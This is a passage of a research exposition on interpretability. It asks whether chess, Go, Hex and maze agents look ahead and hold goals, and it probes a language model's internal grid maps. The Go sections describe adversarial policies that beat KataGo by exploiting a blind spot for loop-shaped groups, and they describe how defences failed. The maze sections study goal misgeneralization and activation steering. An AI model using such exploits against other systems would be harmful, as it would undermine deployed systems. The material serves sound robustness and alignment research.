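| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 23.3% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 7.4% | 2.4% |
| Layer 14 (output) | 5.8% | 0.2% | 24.7% | 37.0% |

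The right move ranks first from layer 0 to layer 13. The complete network instead ranks retreating the queen to c8 highest, which leaves Black almost five pawns behind in Stockfish's evaluation.

Layer 0's four highest-rated moves are all queen captures, including two that lose the queen, so the layer probably favours captures in general and has not found the mate. At layer 12, the probability of the capture on f1 rises to 88 per cent and the capture on h2 almost disappears, which is consistent with the network having distinguished the queen sacrifice that works from the one that doesn't. Layer 12 also contains the head that carries information from the third move to the first. When Sandmann and colleagues cut that link, the final probability of the right move fell from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent, so some of the original 5.8 per cent came from look-ahead.

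The value head is harder to interpret. It gives Black a 1.4 per cent chance of winning in the puzzle position, 99.8 per cent after the capture on f1 and 0.3 per cent after the retreat to c8. In 97.0 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, it rates the position after the right move above the position after the network's own move. But the researchers obtained the later evaluations by making each move and running the network again on the new position, which amounts to a search one move deep. The network can recognise that the right move is good once it has been made, but in this puzzle its evaluation beforehand gives no sign that it had found the mate.

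### Was the solution there by luck?

A solution that appears in an earlier layer is weak evidence by itself, because there are many layers to choose from and most of the solutions are checks or captures, which the earlier layers tend to favour anyway. The network's preferences also fluctuate from layer to layer in puzzles that it solves. In one, the winning knight sacrifice led with 39 per cent at layer 11, lost the lead to a rook move at layer 12, and finished with 88 per cent.

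Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on the forgotten puzzles. The square of the third move again had an unusually large effect in the middle and later layers, though smaller than in solved puzzles. In 61.6 per cent of cases, cutting the link from the third move to the first mattered more than cutting the other 4,095 links. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles.

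A further test by Sandmann and colleagues comes closest to answering the question of luck. They took the forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the right move still ranked first just before the last layer. When they cut the one link, the right move lost first place in 29.9 per cent of these puzzles, so its ranking there depended on information about the third move. In the rest, other heads may have carried the same information, or simpler preferences may have been enough to keep the move first.

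So the network does look ahead in forgotten puzzles, though the look-ahead is somewhat weaker or harder to detect than in solved ones. There is good evidence that the network has "computed the solution" for some of these puzzles, but this is only plausible for the rest.

### A preference for safety

Since the network tends to replace sacrifices with quiet moves, Sandmann and colleagues suspected that it had learned a general preference for safe play. That preference is sensible in ordinary games, because most sacrifices lose.

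They measured these preferences with formulas from an older version of Stockfish that score features such as king safety and threats. For each layer, they averaged how much the available moves would change a feature, weighting each move by the probability the layer gave it. Suppose a layer gives a probability of 80 per cent to a move that improves king safety by 10 points and 20 per cent to a move that reduces it by 30. Its preference for king safety is then 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. The early and middle layers tended to favour attack, while the late layers tended to favour protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats.

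The researchers then changed the activations at layer 13 so that the opponent's threats had less influence on the network's moves. They had worked out the direction of the change from ordinary positions. With this change, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed, but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Random changes of the same size helped much less.

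This is good evidence that a late preference for safety causes many of the wrong moves. It is weaker evidence that the network had already found the right moves, because with the same change it also solved 34.4 per cent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved. Puzzles reward bold play, so making a network bolder should help with some of them whatever it has computed. The preference also doesn't explain every case. In another forgotten puzzle, a queen sacrifice led to mate, but the complete network preferred a queen capture on a7.

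To test whether the network's training would have favoured the wrong moves, Sandmann and colleagues ran the forgotten puzzles through the search used in training. On average, 93.1 per cent of the search's visits went to the right move, so training on these positions would have taught the network to play it. The network presumably fails because it applies a habit that works in most positions to rare ones where it doesn't.

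Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks of different sizes, but they ran causal tests on only one. They also don't know how the network implements its preference for safety, and the Stockfish formulas are only a stand-in for whatever features it uses.

### Did Leela miss the mate?

An observer who saw only the network's moves would say that it missed the mate in two. She would be right about its choice, since it gave 94 per cent of the probability to other moves and evaluated Black's position as losing. The researchers obtained the policy at layer 12 by switching off the rest of the network. In normal play nothing acts on that policy, so its leading move wasn't a decision that the network later reversed.

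The network could probably look two moves ahead. Its information about the mating move still made the sacrifice several times more likely than it would otherwise have been. Sandmann and colleagues say that safety preferences override the solution, which seems fair for puzzles like this one, where both the look-ahead and the late change are visible.

A player who rejects a move has usually judged that it leads to something worse. There is no evidence that the network compared the mate with the queen retreat, so saying that it found the mate and rejected it goes too far. The late layers seem to favour safe moves in general, which is more like the disposition of the program that brings its queen out early. That preference outweighed the sacrifice even though the value head, when given the position after the sacrifice, rated that position as almost certainly winning.

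The line that ends in mate affected the probabilities, so the network looked ahead. But that line didn't determine the move the network played, so it wasn't the plan behind that move, and the network didn't retreat its queen in order to give mate. The Sokoban network, in contrast, usually follows the plan in its activations.

The opposite conclusion may well be right for the full engine. In this position, the search initially favours the retreat, because the network gives it 37 per cent and the sacrifice only 5.8 per cent. But when the search first visits the sacrifice, the value head gives a win probability of 99.8 per cent. Q for that move is then close to 1, while Q for the retreat is close to −1, so almost every later visit should go to the sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues found that the engine does recover forgotten puzzles, given enough search. When it plays the sacrifice, its search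 tree contains the line that justifies the move, so we can say with some confidence that the engine gave up the queen to force mate.

That confidence depends on the amount of search. If the engine can evaluate only one position, it plays the network's top move and retreats the queen. Sandmann and colleagues also ran the engine with the policy from just before the last layer, and it solved forgotten puzzles with less search, but the last layer helped on puzzles that the network already solved. Anyone asking whether "Leela" found the mate therefore has to specify whether they mean the network or the engine, and how many positions the engine may examine.

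## Do Go networks read ahead as their play suggests?

Strong Go programs combine a neural network with search, as the chess program Leela Chess Zero does. Spectators say these programs have aims as well as foresight, and one claim about their aims is fairly easy to check.

### Winning by half a point

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board wins. White gets a bonus for moving second, often 7.5 points, and the half point rules out draws.

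In May 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, by half a point. Narrow wins like this were typical. In games that AlphaGo played against itself, the professional Michael Redmond often found the winning side giving away points near the end, so that a lead of 2.5 points might shrink to 0.5, but it never gave away enough to lose. Chalkdust, a mathematics magazine, quotes the journal *Nature* as writing that AlphaGo "seems to be holding back its power".

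DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, gave a simpler explanation, according to VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017). He told reporters that AlphaGo always tries to maximise its probability of winning, not its margin. This fits AlphaGo's training, in which DeepMind adjusted the policy network towards winning games and trained the value network to predict only who would win.

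Suppose AlphaGo can play a solid move that wins 99 games in 100, usually by one point, or an invasion that wins 95 in 100, usually by 15. A player that maximizes its chance of winning will choose the solid move, giving up points for safety. But many of the moves that Redmond noticed did not make a win any more likely. Once a win is certain, every move that preserves it is equally good for such a player, however many points it scores. The points AlphaGo lost in those cases were only a side effect, not something it gave up in order to win.

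Researchers could test this explanation by giving the opponent two more points elsewhere on the board. The careless moves would then lose the game, so a player trying to win should stop making them.

Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, measured something similar in KataGo, an open-source program that learns in much the same way. They compared its moves with those of a solver that plays certain endgames perfectly. In 345 positions from one set, KataGo's stronger network always chose a move that kept the best possible result, even without search. It chose a move with the greatest local value in only 72.8 per cent of them. Husna and Müller suggest that KataGo focuses on finding any win. However, every move with the greatest local value also keeps the best result, so the second figure could not have been higher than the first. They also report that the network hasn't learned the relative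 values of some similar moves. The extra points may have no effect on KataGo's choice, or the network may fail to identify the moves that gain them.

The same goal should make a program take risks when it is behind, since a narrow defeat is no better than a heavy one. AlphaGo lost game four of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, and Kierulf, in *Wishful Thinking*, criticises its moves 87 and 161. Both were threats that Lee could easily refute, and they lost AlphaGo points or later opportunities. A threat with an obvious answer is a poor gamble, so the goal of winning doesn't explain these moves by itself. AlphaGo must also have misjudged the threats or had no moves left that it rated higher.

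### Reading a ladder

Stones of one colour that are next to each other along the lines form a *group*. The empty points next to a group are its *liberties*, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last of them.

In a *ladder*, the attacker leaves a group with one liberty. The defender adds a stone, which gives the group two, and the attacker takes one away again. The group zigzags diagonally across the board until it reaches the edge, where the attacker captures it. If one of the defender's stones (a *ladder breaker*) already lies in the path, the group can usually connect to it and escape. An attacker that starts ladders only when there is no breaker seems to have read the whole sequence in advance.

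KataGo's play is poor evidence that Go networks read ahead, because its network receives an input marking stones that a ladder could capture. The network in Leela Zero, an open-source copy of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (and a different program from Leela Chess Zero), has no such input. In 2023 researchers tested this network without search on 50 pairs of boards. Each pair showed the same ladder with and without a breaker, with the attacker to move. On average, the network gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of 39.7 per cent without a breaker and 3.4 per cent with one.

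So the network takes account of a stone some distance away, but its moves don't show how. Each of its 40 layers has 256 *channels*, which are maps of the board with one number per point. The researchers ran the network on the board without a breaker, replaced the values in chosen channels with those from the matching board that has a breaker, and measured how much of the gap between the two log probabilities this closed.

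Overwriting channel 118 in the first five layers, which changed only 5 × 361 = 1,805 numbers, closed 79.9 per cent of the gap. Closing that much of the gap would lower the probability of the ladder move from 39.7 per cent to about 5.6 per cent. Overwriting the next most influential channel closed 15.7 per cent of the gap.

### Step by step, or at a glance?

The network could detect a breaker by working through the ladder move by move, or by checking whether a stone lies on the right diagonal. Both methods would produce the same moves on these boards.

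The internal evidence favours the check. Information can travel at most two points per layer in each direction. On one board, information about the breaker therefore needed at least four layers to reach the start of the ladder, and by the fifth layer channel 118 already differed sharply between the two boards. Playing out a ladder of that length takes about thirty moves, because each diagonal step requires two moves from each side. The network is unlikely to have worked through thirty positions in so few layers.

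Channel 118 also doesn't depend on a ladder being present. When the researchers removed the ladder by moving one of the attacker's stones, the network's preferred moves changed completely, but the channel hardly changed. Ladders that run in the other three directions seem to have similar channels. The researchers used only two starting lengths for their ladders because the network evaluated shorter and longer ones much less accurately, which would be odd if it read each move in turn.

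People can use the same shortcut by following the diagonal with their eyes. It works because of how the ladder would unfold, but using it doesn't require imagining the moves. Channel 118 is therefore weaker evidence of look-ahead than Jenner and colleagues' results in chess, where the network needed information about a particular later move. The later layers still have to recognise the ladder and combine it with the signal about the breaker, but the researchers didn't work out how. They also couldn't fully explain how the signal forms. The components they identified as important recovered only about 40 per cent of its effect.

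### A group that runs in a circle

An *eye* is an empty point that a group surrounds. A group with two separate eyes is *alive*, which means the opponent can't capture it. The opponent would have to fill both eyes, but a stone placed in either one would have no liberties. A group with fewer eyes may still survive by connecting to a living group or by capturing some of the stones around it.

KataGo usually judges such matters far better than people do. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program specifically to beat KataGo. This attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and used KataGo's own network to predict its replies. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The table shows how often the attacker won when KataGo used different amounts of search.

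| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits.

In a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90 per cent before move 10. At move 20 the attacker began a small group in one corner that looked dead. KataGo surrounded it with a chain of stones that formed a closed loop, and from move 74 the attacker gradually surrounded the loop from outside. KataGo could have saved the loop with a simple move until the attacker's move 189, after which the loop was lost. In most games KataGo's estimate stayed above 99 per cent most of the time, and it often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

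Longer searches help, but not reliably. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move after about 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight. They also tested five positions from games it had lost while searching a million visits per move, and it chose a losing move in all five even with a billion visits. The search relies on the network's evaluations, so if the network rates the loop as almost certainly safe, lines in which KataGo doesn't defend it get good evaluations until they reach the capture itself.

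### One stone that changes the evaluation

To find where the error arises, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two. The group formed a complete loop in one position and had a gap in the other. The difference didn't affect whether any group could survive, who was ahead or what the best move was, but in two of the pairs it dramatically changed many KataGo networks' evaluations.

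Breaking the loop changed two or three channels in layer 26 across the whole board, and no earlier layer showed a comparable change. The same channels differed between the original network and a later version trained on loops. As a control, the researchers made a similarly small change to a position where the loop was already broken, and the channels no longer stood out.

These channels clearly respond to loops, but Wang and colleagues didn't overwrite them to see whether KataGo would then defend its group. The original and retrained networks already differ noticeably around layer 21, so the mistake may begin before layer 26. The ladder study gives stronger evidence about cause because its researchers overwrote channels.

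### Attempts to correct the error

From December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, started about 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with loops. The original attacker soon lost almost every game against the retrained networks. After the attacker was trained further, it won 47 per cent of games against a network from May 2023 that used 4,096 visits of search per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. They built one by alternately training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds, and the other by replacing KataGo's usual type of network, which passes information between neighbouring points, with a transformer. They trained new attackers against each defender, and every attacker in the table won by capturing loops.

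| Defender | Search per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 visits | 78% |

The defences increased the computation needed for an attack, and each defender learned to beat the attackers it had trained against. But attackers could still fool a defender with a loop of a different size or with different stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues report that people find these variations about equally easy to handle.

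### Was KataGo trying to keep its group alive?

A spectator who had assumed that KataGo was trying to keep its group alive might reconsider after seeing it ignore a simple saving move. She could conclude that it never had this goal, or that it had the goal but wrongly took the group to be safe.

KataGo would play elsewhere while the attacker closed in whether it didn't care about the group or falsely believed the group was safe. Only the false belief predicts that KataGo would defend the group, if it still could, once it detected the danger. KataGo's improvement with more search in eight of the ten positions fits the false belief better. So does the sharp drop in its estimated chance of winning just before the capture, which shows that this estimate depends heavily on the group.

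McGregor and colleagues' theorem implies that an observer can always keep attributing a goal to an agent by inventing a suitable false belief, so she needs evidence of that belief besides the moves it is meant to explain. KataGo's value estimate provides some, since it is wrong in the way the explanation requires and can change dramatically when a single stone completes a loop. CoinRun's critic was a poor guide to its agent's goal, but KataGo's search uses the value estimate to choose moves. KataGo's network also predicts which player will own each point, though this output isn't used in play. Checking it for the points of the loop would be a more direct test of the belief.

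False belief is therefore the better explanation, but the original claim was slightly wrong. KataGo keeps groups alive in order to win, and it could lose one and still win if it were far enough ahead. As long as it judged the loop to be safe, it also had no reason to play any move to save it.

It is harder to say exactly what KataGo believed. Wu suspects that the network counts eyes by passing partial counts from point to point, so that it counts the same partial eye repeatedly as the counts go round a loop. It would then treat the group as having several eyes, and groups with several eyes were almost always alive in training. The transformer's defeats show that the weakness isn't limited to KataGo's type of network, though a transformer might learn to count in a similar way. A player with a general grasp of eyes shouldn't need to learn about each kind of loop separately. It is fair to say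 that KataGo thought the group was alive, but saying that it thought the group had two eyes may credit it with a concept it lacks.

Another of Tseng and colleagues' attackers, which doesn't use loops, exposed a mistake that is harder to explain this way. It beat the December 2023 network in 91 per cent of games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give up two stones for nothing. KataGo then couldn't capture a stone back, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. Tseng and colleagues point out that the exchange wouldn't have helped KataGo even without that rule, so a mistake about the rule can't fully explain it. KataGo may have estimated its chance of winning as so high that losing two stones made little difference, as with AlphaGo's careless endgame moves.

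### Does the attacker set a trap?

The attacker is a weak Go player, though its play against KataGo makes it seem much more cunning than KataGo. It starts a group that looks dead, lets KataGo surround it, and finishes encircling KataGo's surrounding stones over a hundred moves later. But a Go novice among the researchers beat the attacker by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked at about a beginner's level.

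The attacker could still be setting a trap even though it loses to people. The trap depends on the opponent misjudging a group in a way that KataGo does and people don't. The attacker's search used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' replies, so it was mistaken about how they would play.

The attacker's defeats by KataGo are more informative. Wang and colleagues examined ten, and in four the attacker could have captured the loop at once or on its next turn but let KataGo save it. In some of these cases the attacker had modelled KataGo as playing without search and predicted that it wouldn't defend, so delaying the capture seemed safe. The researchers then took five positions from other games in which the attacker had missed a win, and had it simulate KataGo's search as well. The attacker found the right move in all five, though one required 100,000 simulated visits. At this stage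 the attacker's moves depend on what it predicts KataGo will do, so it is reasonable to say that it leaves the loop alone because it expects to capture it later.

There is much less reason to say this of move 20. The capture was more than 160 moves away, much too far for a search of 600 visits to follow. Searching more didn't improve the attacker's results and may have made them worse. The early moves are more likely to be habits that training reinforced because they often led to a capture later.

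One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from the attacker's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 per cent of the time. He presumably had the capture in mind when he began his corner group, but his opening moves don't distinguish him from the attacking program.

### Concepts in Hex

The Go studies looked inside networks on a small number of chosen positions. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), Lovering, Forde and colleagues ran probes and behavioural tests on the same nine concepts at 21 points while an agent learned the board game Hex. The agent was trained in the style of DeepMind's AlphaZero, with a network and a search. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of pieces, and pieces never move or leave the board.

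One of the concepts is the *bridge*, two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player connects the pieces by filling the other. For each concept, the researchers trained probes to tell boards that contained it from boards that didn't, then compared their accuracy with that of probes trained on scrambled boards. For the behavioural tests, they set up 100 boards per concept. On the bridge boards, the opponent filled one of the two cells, and the agent could win only by filling the other.

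By the end of training, the agent could use all the concepts that help connect pieces. It began to improve on the behavioural tests before the probes became more accurate, and the full agent passed the tests before the network's own policy did. Lovering and colleagues infer that the search found the concepts first and the network learned them later. Partway through training, an observer who saw only the agent's moves could therefore have credited the network with knowledge that came from the search.

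The agreement between the two kinds of test has limits. Lovering and colleagues made no interventions, so they can't tell whether the agent used the information the probes found. In every test of a connecting concept, the opponent was also about to complete a winning chain, so an agent might pass these tests by learning to block such chains.

The agent did worse with *dead cells*, which can't affect the result whoever fills them. Playing there wastes a move, but the fully trained agent still did so in 25 per cent of the tests. Lovering and colleagues suggest that it has no reason to avoid wasted moves that don't change the outcome, and Hassabis explained AlphaGo's narrow wins the same way. But their probes detected dead cells less well than most other concepts, so the agent may not have recognised them. Testing it in positions where one wasted move loses the game would help to separate these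 explanations, because an agent that recognises dead cells but is indifferent to wasting moves should stop filling them there.

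## Do maze agents represent the goals that their routes suggest?

Langosco and colleagues, who trained the CoinRun agents, also trained agents to find cheese in mazes. One agent had only found cheese near the top right corner during training. In new mazes, it often went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere, but it sometimes turned towards the cheese instead. Its behaviour therefore partly fits a goal of reaching the cheese and partly fits a goal of reaching the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied this agent's routes and then its activations.

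The agent is a policy network with 3.5 million weights. It receives the whole maze as a small colour picture and has no memory of earlier moves. In training, the cheese lay on a random free square in the top right 5 by 5 block, and the agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching it. The cheese could be a few squares from the corner, so the agent had to learn something about the cheese as well as how to reach the corner. Networks that trained with the cheese in a 1 by 1 or 2 by 2 block never went after cheese outside the top right region.

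### Predicting the choice at a fork

The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route to the cheese and one to the corner. In many mazes the two routes start out the same and split at one square, the *decision square*. Mini and colleagues ran the agent once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They discarded those that had no decision square or had the cheese in the region where it appeared during training, which left 5,239. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these, so an observer who always predicted "cheese" would be right that often.

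The researchers then used logistic regression, a standard way of predicting a yes-or-no outcome from several measurements. With three distances as inputs, it predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4 per cent of mazes that they had held back for testing:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

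The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these was larger. The cheese's distance from the corner mattered most. Leaving it out reduced accuracy to 75.9 per cent, while leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point. The team's earlier blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023), describes a maze where the agent went four squares out of its way to get the cheese, and another, with the cheese further from the corner, where it didn't go even two.

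The effect of the third distance, the straight line from the decision square to the cheese, is surprising because an agent that only wanted to reach the cheese quickly would count steps. Cheese just behind a long wall is close in a straight line but many steps away. In a follow-up analysis, two members of the team, Peli and Alex, found strong evidence that the other two distances influence the agent's decision, but only weak evidence for this one. Mini and colleagues also ran the regression on 13 networks that had trained with cheese regions of different sizes. Cheese-seeking was less likely at greater values of the other two distances in all 13, but the straight-line distance from the decision square had no effect in three and the opposite effect in one.

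Raising accuracy from 71.4 to 82.4 per cent removes a little over a third of the mistakes an observer would make by always predicting that the agent will reach the cheese. Some of the remaining mistakes are probably unavoidable, because the agent draws each move at random from the network's probabilities and the researchers ran each maze only once.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent pursues different goals in different contexts. The regression shows that the agent doesn't choose at random at each fork, but habits tied to particular parts of the maze would be just as predictable.

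### Eleven maps of the cheese

The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 by 16 map of activations across the picture. The researchers looked through these maps while moving the cheese around and found 11 channels in which high activations followed it.

To find out whether the network uses these channels, the researchers replaced the values in all 11 with values from a different maze. If the channels affect the agent only through the cheese's location, values from a maze with different walls but the cheese in the same place shouldn't change the agent's choice. Values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should often change it. In tests on 200 mazes, the most probable move at the decision square changed in 11 per cent of cases when the cheese was in the same place, and in 40 per cent when it wasn't.

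The move changed 11 per cent of the time even when the cheese's location stayed the same, which shows that the channels also affect behaviour through something other than that location. A new location changed the move only 40 per cent of the time, but this is partly to be expected, because the new cheese may lie in the same direction as the old one or in a part of the maze where the agent would ignore it. When the values came from a maze with the cheese in the bottom right, for example, the agent usually headed for the top right.

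The contrast was smaller when the researchers averaged the change in the agent's move probabilities over every free square in 30 mazes. Giving the 11 channels values from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed the probabilities by 0.88 per cent, while values from mazes with the cheese in random places changed them by 1.26 per cent. For 11 other channels, the figures were 0.60 and 0.54 per cent. Mini and colleagues admit that the contrast is weaker than they would expect if the first 11 channels tracked only the cheese, but point out that such an average can't distinguish many trivial changes from a few large ones at important squares.

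### Redirecting the agent

The researchers set a single activation in channel 55, one of the 11, to 5.5 at a place of their choosing. The agent then often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

To measure this, they removed the cheese and targeted each square in turn. The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct route to the target. An agent that makes each of ten correct moves with probability 0.65 scores 0.65, but it completes the route without a wrong step only about 1.3 per cent of the time (0.65¹⁰). In 13 by 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. It was higher still when they left the network unedited and put real cheese on the target square.

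Placing real cheese in the maze steers the agent better than editing the network's activations does. Real cheese changes the picture, so every part of the network that responds to cheese receives the same information. An edit changes a few channels at one layer, while the other channels still reflect a maze with no cheese. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits that they didn't find.

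That is likely, but the edit also only crudely imitates what real cheese does to the 11 channels. It puts one high value in each, at a strength the researchers tuned by hand, whereas real cheese produces a pattern of values. Since all later layers work from these 128 channels, copying every value from a maze with cheese on the target square would have exactly the same effect as real cheese. The missing influence must therefore come from the other 117 channels, the finer pattern within the 11, or both. Copying the natural pattern into only the 11 channels and calculating the same score would show how much each contributes.

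The edits also worked less well for squares far from the route to the top right corner. Turner guessed that editing about 11 activations would succeed half the time for targets in the top left and about 14 per cent of the time for targets in the bottom right.

### A desire for cheese or a belief about it?

A reader of the blog post asked why the team described channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation rather than its belief about where the cheese is. This is a good question because an agent that avoided cheese would also need to keep track of where the cheese is.

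Another of the team's experiments supports the reader's interpretation. They recorded the agent's activations at the start of a maze with and without the cheese, then subtracted the difference, which they call the *cheese vector*, from its activations throughout the run. In tests on 100 mazes, this made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese. In many mazes it moved as it would have without the cheese, though in a few it didn't. The subtraction therefore seems mostly to hide the cheese from the agent. Adding the cheese vector had no effect, which makes sense if the agent could already see the cheese clearly.

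Turner replied that by "motivation" he meant whatever part of the computation draws the agent to a place that depends on where the cheese is, including the signal for the cheese's location. In any case, redirecting the agent provides evidence about its goal as well as its beliefs. If channel 55 only recorded the cheese's location, and the rest of the network didn't use that record to approach the cheese, moving the signal wouldn't attract the agent to a new place. Moving it does attract the agent, which shows that the network uses the cheese's location as the goal requires, at least in part of the maze.

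### Two goals, or one with a trigger?

The agent's behaviour could have at least three explanations. It might have two goals, the cheese and the corner, and pursue whichever attracts it more. The cheese might be its only goal, and it might follow a default route to the top right unless the cheese is close enough to trigger pursuit. Or it might have location biases, so that cheese attracts it more in the parts of the picture where it used to find cheese.

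These explanations lead to different predictions about altered mazes. The table is based on the assumption that any pull from the corner weakens with distance, as the cheese's pull does.

| Change to the maze | Two goals | One goal with a trigger | Location biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make only the route to the corner longer | Goes to the cheese more often | No change | No change |
| Shift the decision square and the cheese together towards the bottom left | Goes to the cheese more often | No change | Goes to the cheese less often |
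| Wall off the corner | Goes to the cheese wherever it is | Still ignores distant cheese | Still ignores cheese in the bottom left |

The behavioural data are relevant to the first two rows. If the agent were weighing the corner against the cheese, it should go to the cheese more often when the corner is further from the decision square. Turner and colleagues at first found such an effect, but Peli and Alex later concluded that it was a statistical artefact. On its own, the distance from the decision square to the corner predicted the agent's choice no better than always guessing "cheese". This is evidence against two goals that compete in this simple way, though the corner might attract the agent equally at any distance.

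The strongest predictor was how close the cheese was to the corner, which is evidence for location biases. But location can't be the whole explanation, because the agent reached the cheese in most of the mazes even though the cheese was outside its training region, and it was more likely to go to cheese in a given place if the walk was shorter. The evidence best fits a default route to the top right combined with a pull towards cheese that depends on both its location and its distance. Random mazes differ in many ways at once, so making the changes in the table one at a time would be a better test.

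In some mazes the agent goes to neither the cheese nor the top-right corner, so even the combination of these two goals doesn't fully explain its behavior. Turner and colleagues say they first dismissed these cases as exceptions because they expected to find a top-right goal and a cheese goal. They now think that the agent has some kind of top-right goal, but that its goals are richer than those two.

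### Signposts that stop pointing to the cheese

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023) examined the last convolutional layer of the same network, near the point where the network chooses a move. Many channels in this layer correspond to a direction. In mazes like those in training, the total activation of channel 73 is high when the route to the cheese leads right, and that of channel 121 is high when the route leads up.

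The study looked at decision squares where channel 73's total was above 30. The agent went right at about 98 per cent of them, whether or not the maze was like those in training. In training-like mazes, the cheese was to the right in 98 per cent of these cases. When the cheese was outside its training region, it was to the right in only 33 per cent of cases, and the corner was to the right in most of the others. The later layers respond to the signal in the same way in both kinds of maze, but the signal reliably indicates the way to the cheese only in training-like mazes.

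An intervention supports this explanation. Researchers tested the agent in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, where it rarely needs to go up to reach the cheese. Setting channel 121 to zero raised the share of mazes in which the agent found the cheese from 40 to 52 per cent. So the channel helps push the agent upwards, which in these mazes hinders it more often than it helps.

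The study suggests that many components each push the agent in a direction, some towards the cheese and some towards the corner, and that the last layers add up these pushes. It also offers what it calls a wild guess about how this arose. The agent may first have learned to go to the corner and then begun to learn about the cheese, and training may have ended before the old tendency disappeared.

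This account makes it harder to say how many goals the agent has. Cheese-seeking and corner-seeking share the same direction channels near the end of the network, so researchers shouldn't expect to find a separate mechanism for each goal there. Earlier in the network, the two are easier to separate. Mini and colleagues made a *top-right vector* by subtracting the activations for a maze from those for a version with a path reaching further into the corner. Adding this vector drew the agent towards the corner, and adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects. If the top-right vector simply represented a desire for the corner, subtracting it should have made the agent less likely to go there, but it didn't.

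### How cheese-seeking spreads

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built similar mazes in which the training corner was the top left. They varied the share of training mazes where the cheese was away from the corner. With standard training, agents kept going to the corner instead of the cheese until this share reached about 10 per cent. With methods that repeatedly trained the agent on mazes where it did much worse than it could have, a share of 1 per cent was enough for agents to go to the cheese.

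Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested agents in 122 mazes that differed only in where the cheese was, which is close to an ideal counterfactual test. Agents reached the cheese in a larger share of positions when more of the training mazes separated the intended goal from the wrong one, or when the training method was better. An agent can therefore seek the cheese in some parts of a maze but not others, so there may be no single answer for the whole maze to whether it "has the goal". The researchers say only that a misgeneralising agent behaves "as if" it were pursuing the wrong goal, and don't claim to have found that goal inside it.

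The internal evidence confirms that the location of the cheese guides the route of Mini and colleagues' agent, and the behavioural evidence shows where this influence weakens. It is fair to call cheese one of the agent's goals near the top right, but in the bottom left that description often predicts the wrong move.

### A language model's blurred map

Arghal and colleagues used internal evidence to explain an agent's mistakes, whereas in the cheese mazes it refined a conclusion that the routes already suggested. Their agent, the language model GPT-OSS-20B, performed equally well when they reflected or rotated its grids, but it made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. If the model misrepresented its own position or the goal's, a step away from the shortest route might have been a sensible way to pursue the goal, even though an observer could take it as a sign that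 the agent had stopped pursuing it.

To reconstruct what the model "believed", the researchers took its activations at the end of the prompt, before it began to reason in writing. They trained probes to predict whether each square was the agent, the goal, a wall, open space, or outside the grid. A probe with a hidden layer labelled about 70 per cent of squares correctly overall. On 11 by 11 grids it labelled 75.7 per cent correctly, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe. The activations therefore contain this information in a form that takes some computation to extract, whereas very simple probes could decode the plans in the Sokoban network.

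The decoded maps were blurred and showed walls poorly. The probe labelled the true goal square as the goal in 83 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on grid size, but often gave neighbouring squares the same label. The square it rated most likely to be the goal was on average less than two squares from the true one, even on 15 by 15 grids.

The probe's accuracy fell from 75 to 60 per cent after the model had reasoned in writing. Arghal and colleagues suggest that by then the activations have shifted from representing the grid towards choosing the next move.

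### Wrong moves on the right map

Suppose the goal is three squares directly above the model, but the decoded map puts it one square further right. A step to the right would then be a mistake on the true grid but a good move on the decoded map. The researchers counted how often the model's mistakes were good moves on the decoded map.

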